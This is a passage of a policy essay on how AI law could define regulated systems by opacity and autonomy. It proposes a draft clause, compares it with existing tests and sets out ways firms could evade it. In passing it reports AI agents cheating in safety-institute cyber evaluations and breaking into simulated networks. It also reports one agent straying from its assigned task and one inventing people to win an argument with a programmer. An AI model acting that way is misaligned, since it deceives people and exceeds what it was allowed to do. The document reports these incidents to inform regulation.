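Another practical reason to look at capability first is that it can be tested before a model is released. A developer decides whether to release a model before knowing who will connect it to what. Once the developer publishes the parameters, it cannot take them back or require anyone to keep an approval step. A regulator who waits to see how autonomous the deployments are may act too late.

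The institute's results from December 2026 show how quickly the danger can change. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had hardened the network and planted no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per attempt, so $17,000 would pay for about 100 attempts.

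The conditions favoured an attacker because the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But a criminal needs only one badly defended company and can take time to find it.

Capability matters for accidents too, because it affects how much damage a bad action can do. An earlier UK AISI study examined unprompted cheating by models in the institute's cyber evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that the consequences could grow with capability even if the cheating rate stays the same. An agent that cheats in 1% of its tasks can do far more damage if it can break into a hospital's network than if it can only edit its own files. A more capable model would also have less trouble with the practical obstacles that stopped Mythos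 5 and GPT-5.5 in simulations.

For misuse, capability is clearly the better guide. It is weaker for the other cases in the table, since the Robodebt formula could only divide by 26 and compare figures. Capability also indicates how bad an event could be, but not whether anyone will cause it. Most people who can buy a very capable model use it for ordinary work, and the institute's two Astra models are presumably used far more for spreadsheets than for break-ins.

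### Where the system is used

Another view is that harm arises from how a system is used, so the law should regulate uses. Waller, Bryson and Ebers, who write on AI law and policy, have each defended versions of it. Averaging income is harmless as a classroom exercise but can do serious harm when a welfare office does it. The same neural network architecture can sort holiday photos or decide whose bank account to freeze. Losing a benefit is just as bad for a person when the software is simple, and a law that covers only sophisticated systems gives agencies a reason to use crude ones.

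Rules on use can also draw on the long experience of welfare tribunals, which know what evidence should support a debt, and transplant authorities, which know what makes a waiting list fair. They can write rules for the decision itself, such as a ban on estimating fortnightly income from an annual total, and apply them to a clerk, a formula or a neural network. Robodebt and the kidney formula are strong evidence for this approach, because a rule about the decision would have covered both without a definition of AI.

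Regulating by use depends on knowing the use in advance. This was easy for Robodebt, because the government had chosen the use. Anthropic used Haiku 4.5 to produce example tasks on web pages, which no legislator would list as high-risk, but the agent itself turned this into giving evidence in a murder case. The institute was using Mythos 5 to attack a simulated network, and the maintainer who received the malicious code had no connection with that use. The more freely an agent can choose its actions, the less its owner's stated purpose helps predict what it will do. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) predicts that this will matter beyond testing, as people give models longer tasks without supervision.

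A legislator could try to fix the list of high-risk uses by adding "agents with access to the open internet". That would probably help, but the new entry describes a system's autonomy, because it specifies what the system may do without approval.

Schuett's proposal offers a way to combine these views because it starts from a risk rather than from any one property. Policymakers would decide which risk they want to reduce, work out which properties of a system cause it, and define only those properties in the law. Schuett looks for these properties in a system's technique, application and capabilities. A rule against discrimination might cover supervised learning, since such models can copy the bias in past decisions. A rule against accidents might cover reinforcement learning, where a system can find a harmful shortcut to a high score.

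Applied to the incidents here, this method would give different laws different triggers. A law against AI-assisted hacking would depend on what a model can do, while a law on wrongful debts would apply to the decision, whatever software produces it. Autonomy would be central to a law about agents that harm outsiders while doing ordinary work, and opacity would help determine how far that law could rely on testing before release. Neither property would have to define AI in general.

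The first step is the difficult one, because policymakers can name only the risks they have thought of. UK AISI exists to look for dangerous behaviour, yet it said the July incident reached "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". A law written in June 2026 to reduce known risks from security tests would probably have covered leaks and escapes from the test environment, but not an agent that invented people to win an argument with a volunteer programmer. Opacity and autonomy are less precise than a named risk, but a legislator can use them without predicting what the system will do.

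## What would a law built on opacity and autonomy cover, and how could firms avoid it?

The draft clause below illustrates what a law built on opacity and autonomy would cover. No legislature has considered it, and its numbers are only starting points.

1. This Act applies to a computer system if its outputs or actions could injure a person, cut off an essential service or cost a person more than €1,000, and if it scores at least 2 for [both opacity and autonomy] [either opacity or autonomy].
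2. A system scores 3 for opacity until its developer shows that a lower score is correct.
3. A person's approval of an action counts only if that person has evidence besides the system's output, enough time to consider it and the authority to refuse. Reviewers must also reject at least 80% of the errors that the regulator plants in their work.
4. The scores cover everything between the input and the effect on people, whichever companies own the parts.

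The brackets in paragraph 1 hold two alternative versions of the law. Both use the same scale:

| Score | Opacity | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person with the printed rules and a calculator can work out any result within 30 minutes | The system takes no action, or a person approves each one |
| 1 | Assessors predict its results with a skill of at least 0.9 | It acts without approval, but a person can undo each action before it causes a loss |
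| 2 | Assessors predict its results with a skill of at least 0.5 but below 0.9 | It takes known kinds of action without approval, and some can cause a loss before anyone undoes them |
| 3 | Assessors' skill is below 0.5, or no valid test exists | It can take kinds of action that nobody listed in advance, for example by running its own code on the open internet |

Skill is the measure described earlier, which gives 0 for guessing the most common answer and 1 for perfect prediction. An action is something the system itself makes happen, such as a payment, a refusal or a legal demand. Answering the person who asked a question does not count.

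### Seven systems under five tests

The table compares the clause with three existing kinds of test by applying them to seven systems. It assumes all seven could cause serious harm, so only opacity and autonomy determine whether the clause covers them. The column on high-risk uses applies the EU's list to all software, although under the AI Act a system must also meet the definition in Article 3(1).

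| System | Opacity | Autonomy | EU Article 3(1) | Over 10^26 operations | High-risk use | Both properties | Either property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax spreadsheet that an accountant fills in | 0 | 0 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Logistic regression that refuses loans automatically | 0 | 2 | Disputed | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| More complex credit model with human sign-off | 2 | 0 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
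| Frontier chatbot without tools | 3 | 0 | Yes | Some | No | No | Yes |
| Coding agent on a small open model, with internet access | 3 | 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protein design model | 3 | 0 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Automatic demand to repay a benefit, based on a fixed rule | 0 | 2 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A law that requires both properties covers only one of the seven systems, the coding agent, while a law that requires either covers six. Changing the cut-offs doesn't produce a useful compromise. If the first law accepted scores of 1, it would cover no additional systems, because each of the others scores 0 on at least one property. If the second law required a score of 3, it would no longer cover the regression, the credit model and the debt notice, which are the three systems that make or shape decisions about people's money.

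All five tests exclude the tax spreadsheet, but only while an accountant reads the result and files the return. If a tax office connected the same formula to a program that sends tax demands, its autonomy score would rise to 2.

The regression that automatically refuses loans has a few dozen weights, so a clerk could check any refusal by hand. For the reasons given earlier, it is unclear whether the EU definition covers it. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that it does, because the Commission excludes regression as an aid to computation, whereas using it to decide about people involves adjusting a decision-making model. That reading is sensible, but a lender can't be sure a court would adopt it. The clause avoids this dispute because its coverage depends on who approves the refusal.

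Suppose the credit model with sign-off combines 500 decision trees, with five questions to answer in each. Someone who took five seconds per question would need about three and a half hours to work out one result, so the model can't score 0 for opacity. The table gives it a 2 on the assumption that assessors predict its decisions with a skill of 0.6. Its autonomy score depends entirely on whether the sign-off is real. If it isn't, that score becomes 2 and both versions of the clause apply.

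The list of high-risk uses covers this model either way, because the model assesses creditworthiness. But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that systems for detecting money laundering often fall outside the list's credit entry, because their purpose is not to assess whether someone can repay. The neural network described earlier that freezes suspicious bank accounts could therefore fall outside it too. Under the clause, that network would score at least 2 for autonomy and, unless its developer proved otherwise, 3 for opacity.

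A compute threshold covers **the chatbot** only if its developer used enough operations to train it, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10^26. The list of uses covers it only when someone uses it for a listed purpose, such as ranking job applicants. The chatbot gets a 3 for opacity by default, because nobody has a valid way to score predictions of its free-form answers. It gets a 0 for autonomy because it only replies, which is lenient for a chatbot that gives medical advice to someone who has no doctor to ask. A developer who gave the same model a browser and permission to run code would raise its autonomy score to 3 without retraining it.

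The **coding agent** shows the clearest gain from defining regulated AI by opacity and autonomy. Nannini and colleagues map common kinds of agent to the EU rules each would trigger. For coding agents they list transparency duties, plus the EU's Cyber Resilience Act if the code goes into certain digital products, but no high-risk category. They also note that a draft European cybersecurity standard flags open-ended code execution as a risk, but that standard supports a duty on high-risk systems, and this agent isn't classed as one.

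The clause also creates an enforcement problem. Anyone can download a small open model and connect it to the internet, so the clause could apply to a student working at home. A legislator would probably want to exempt private use or limit the student's duties to a spending cap and a log.

**The protein model.** A law that requires both opacity and autonomy would exclude this model, because a scientist decides whether to make any protein it designs. A law that requires either one would include it for being opaque. That is a poor reason, because someone could use the model to design a toxin even if its workings were well understood, and better interpretability could even take it out of the law's scope. A capability test would suit it better, as would a lower compute threshold for biological models, like the one in President Biden's revoked order.

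The debt-notice system uses a rule as simple as Robodebt's, so Article 3(1) excludes it. The EU's list includes decisions to reclaim public benefits, but only when AI systems make them, so the current law doesn't cover this system. A definition that requires either opacity or autonomy would cover it, while one that requires both would exclude a future Robodebt.

### Approval in name only

If the law covered only systems that are both opaque and autonomous, a firm could avoid it most easily by adding a person to approve the system's decisions. If any click counted as approval, an employee who pressed "accept" all day would reduce the account-freezing network's autonomy score to 0.

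Weitzel suggests a subtler method, in which the developer makes the system express such confidence that the average user rubber-stamps its recommendation. This takes very little work. Many models turn raw scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. With two options, refuse (score a) and approve (score b), the displayed confidence in refusing is

p = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If the scores a and b are 1 and 0, the screen shows 73%. If the developer multiplies both scores by 4 before applying the formula, it shows 98%. The recommendation and its accuracy stay the same, but a reviewer is less likely to question the recommendation.

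According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), people also rubber-stamp automated decisions because following the computer reduces their own responsibility. It adds that many risks of discrimination are similar whether a decision is fully or partly automated. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A firm controls most of those conditions, so it can make its reviewers more or less careful.

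A nominal approval step therefore only appears to lower risk, and it may increase risk if managers relax because they believe someone is checking. Paragraph 3 of the clause addresses this by measuring what reviewers do. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, would have failed by a wide margin. The regulator should choose the planted errors, because a firm could pick absurd ones that any employee would notice. The regulator should also check that displayed confidence matches results, so that about 98 of every 100 recommendations shown at 98% confidence are right.

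A human reviewer's signature alone wouldn't qualify a system for the AI Act's exception for low-risk systems. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the exception depends on whether systems "materially influence the outcome" of a decision, and a reviewer who always agrees with the system is plainly influenced by it. But influence is harder to measure than how often reviewers reject the system's recommendations, and the provider makes the first assessment of whether the exception applies.

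### A simple model as the explanation of a complex one

A lender could keep its complex model and show the regulator a one-page scorecard that usually gives the same answer. Suppose the lender receives 100,000 applications and refuses 10,000, and the scorecard agrees with the real model in 96% of cases. If half of the 4,000 disagreements are applicants whom the lender refused but the scorecard would have accepted, the official explanation is wrong for 2,000 refusals, or one in five.

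The skill measure shows this by comparing the scorecard's 96% accuracy with the accuracy of always guessing "accepted". That guess would be right 90% of the time, so the scorecard's skill is (0.96 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.6, and the model scores 2 for opacity.

Presenting the scorecard doesn't help the applicants, because the complex model still makes the decisions. The law should base the score on the model the lender actually uses. It can let assessors consult a scorecard as an aid, as long as the scorecard's mistakes count against the result, but it has to limit aids to ones a person could work through by hand. Otherwise a developer could train a second neural network to copy the first and give it to the assessors, who could then achieve a skill close to 1 even though nobody understood either network.

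The lender has an honest alternative, which is to replace the complex model with the scorecard.

### A simpler but less accurate model

Replacing the model reduces opacity, but whether it also reduces harm depends on how much accuracy the firm gives up. A lender that chose the simpler of the two credit scorecards described earlier would lose almost no accuracy.

In medical imaging, though, the law could encourage a change that harms patients. Suppose a neural network misses 5 tumours in every 100 and a readable set of rules misses 12. A hospital that switched to the rules to avoid regulation would lower its opacity score from 3 to 0, but it would miss 7 more tumours in every 100.

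The law should make accuracy a separate duty that doesn't depend on the opacity score. A firm that switches to a simpler model could have to report both models' error rates on the same cases and justify any material increase in serious errors. This duty would have to continue to apply after the switch. If the law covers only systems that are both opaque and autonomous, the simpler system falls outside it and the regulator has no power to ask for the figures. A transitional rule could keep systems covered for, say, two years after their score falls.

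### Splitting a system between companies

Suppose a data company sells credit scores that come from a neural network, and a bank runs a short program that refuses anyone who scores below 500. The data company's system is opaque but takes no action beyond answering the bank's query. The bank's program acts alone, but anybody can read its one rule. Neither system is both opaque and autonomous when assessed separately, but together they form an opaque system that refuses loans without approval.

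The split doesn't reduce the risk to applicants and may increase it, because the bank can't examine the network and the data company doesn't see what happens to the people it scores. In the SCHUFA case, which involved a similar arrangement, the EU's Court of Justice declined to treat the score and the refusal as separate matters.

A list of uses is less vulnerable to this. The law firm William Fry notes that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat credit scoring models as high-risk whether the lender deploys them itself or a third party provides them. Paragraph 4 of the clause is meant to do the same for opacity and autonomy by scoring the whole chain, which here scores 3 for opacity and 2 for autonomy.

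Firms could also divide a system to stay below the limit on losses. A company might run twenty agents on one customer's account, each able to spend €900. The law should add up what agents working on the same task could spend, which here comes to €18,000.

### Where one system ends

A law that scores the whole chain has to say where the chain stops. Weitzel considers several boundaries and finds that none works. The law can't draw the boundary around hardware, because one laptop runs unrelated programs and connects to most of the world's other computers, or around files, because two programs can share a file. Programmers also import libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code they may never read. In Weitzel's example, one command imports a Bluetooth library called "bleak", which contains 924 lines of a stranger's code and imports seven more libraries.

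Some parts of an AI system exist only briefly. Weitzel describes a Google research project in which one program prompted a language model to write another program, tested the result and prompted the model for improvements until the new program beat the best known solution to a mathematical puzzle. An inspector who arrived the next day might not find all the code that the system had used.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* offers a more workable division for neural networks. It defines a model as the trained parameters and the architecture needed to use them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface with the outside world, any additional components and the configuration that connects them. An adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters attached to a model, is part of the model. The model does not include the developer's standing instructions, the setting that controls how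 varied the answers are, or a database that the model uses.

For neural networks, opacity comes mostly from the model and autonomy mostly from the rest of the system. A regulator could therefore ask the model's developer for evidence about opacity and the firm that runs the system for a list of the system's permissions. The definitions don't help with the debt notice system, which has no trained parameters. The paper recommends that a law aimed at autonomy or social impact cover such systems explicitly instead of stretching the word "model". The clause does this by referring to any computer system.

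The paper leaves open whether an agent's tools are part of the system, and the coding agent's autonomy score depends on the answer. If its browser and code runner are not part of the system, the system only produces text and scores 0 for autonomy. If they are, the companies that make them might have to comply with the law because of an agent they have never heard of, like the maker of the weather app in Weitzel's earlier example.

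A drafter can avoid both results by counting the agent's permission to use the browser but not the browser itself. The agent's score would then include everything it can cause through the browser, but the browser's maker would have no duties merely because an agent uses it. Weitzel suggests that courts look at whether programs are meant to work together, whether they serve other purposes, and whether they share an owner. Those factors would help identify a supplier that built a tool specially for the agent and should share responsibility.

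One case in the paper shows what can go wrong when companies or regulators treat the parts of an AI system separately. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app that used another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the model could already write such content, but the court looked instead at how they had instructed it, configured its safety limits and designed the app. They have appealed. The clause would also apply to the firm that assembled the system.

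The other case shows that an order against one part of a system can leave the rest in use. Clearview AI built a facial recognition system from billions of photographs collected online. A settlement in the United States restricted access to the company's database of faces but not to the recognition algorithm, which it could still sell.

The paper accepts that firms may divide responsibilities by contract, as long as an identifiable company bears each duty. It supports a proposal by Ze Shen Chin and Koen Holtman that the provider of a new model should state in advance where the model ends. Such a statement would be useful evidence, but a provider could choose the boundary that suits it best. If nobody else has accepted responsibility for a part, a regulator should assign it to the firm whose system finally acts on people.

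Changes after release raise the same problem. Under Commission guidance, a modified model may count as new if the modification uses a third of the original training compute. The paper objects that brief fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, while much larger changes may have little effect. A law based on opacity and autonomy would do better to require a new assessment when a system gains a new permission or its behaviour changes measurably.

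### Scope, risk tier or duty

So far, opacity and autonomy have determined whether a law applies. They could also set the risk tier of systems the law already covers, or trigger particular duties within a law whose scope depends on use or capability.

| Role of the two properties | Cost to firms | Certainty for firms | Demands on the regulator | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the law applies | Every firm with potentially harmful software must check its scores | Low, since a new setting or test result can bring a system in or out | Highest, because it must police systems that firms say are exempt | Covered |
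| Set the risk tier | Covered firms choose between paying for tests and accepting the top tier | Firms know that they are covered, but not how strictly | High, but limited to known systems | Covered if the basic scope includes it |
| Set duties within another law | Covered firms pay only for the duties that their scores require | Highest, if the use or capability is clear | Lowest | Not covered by the EU's high-risk list or a 10^26 threshold |

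Only a rough cost comparison is possible. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. Suppose a lender has 40 programs that could cause a customer a serious loss. Three assess creditworthiness, and 30 score at least 2 on opacity or autonomy. At the Commission's estimate per program, a law that lists regulated uses would cost the lender about €72,000 to €121,000, and a law that covers programs scoring at least 2 on either property would cost it about €716,000 to €1.2 million. The real gap would probably be smaller, because much of the paperwork for similar programs overlaps, and a law with such a wide scope would need lighter duties.

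Testing opacity also takes staff. At ten minutes a case, a test with 300 cases takes 50 hours. If firms asked for 10,000 tests a year, the regulator or its contractors would need around 300 full-time assessors. Using the score only to set a firm's tier would reduce the number of tests, since a firm that didn't want to pay for one could accept a 3 and follow the strictest rules. If the score instead determined whether the law applied at all, almost every firm would have a reason to ask for a test, because a lower score could exempt it.

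EU law already comes close to using autonomy to set duties. The European Commission tells providers to consider a system's autonomy when they design human oversight. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft standard on risk management also requires providers to consider autonomy. A legislator could be more specific by attaching duties to scores. For example, it could require spending limits outside the model and a quick way to appeal for systems with an autonomy score of 2, and require firms to compare a system's predictions with what happened if its opacity score is 2.

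If a firm gets its score wrong under this arrangement, it breaches one duty, but if the score decided whether the law applied, the same mistake could leave a dangerous system with no rules.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. For those agents, a duty to keep behaviour traceable amounts to a ban until someone finds a way to comply. A legislator who doesn't intend a ban should accept other evidence of safety, such as tight permissions and continuous monitoring.

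A scope based on use doesn't give firms complete certainty either. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, almost two years after the Act became law. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists human involvement and complex or agentic systems among the matters the Commission had to clarify. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) also mentions human oversight and interconnected systems. A law based on a list of uses therefore still has to settle how much a reviewer's involvement counts and where one system ends, but for far fewer systems.
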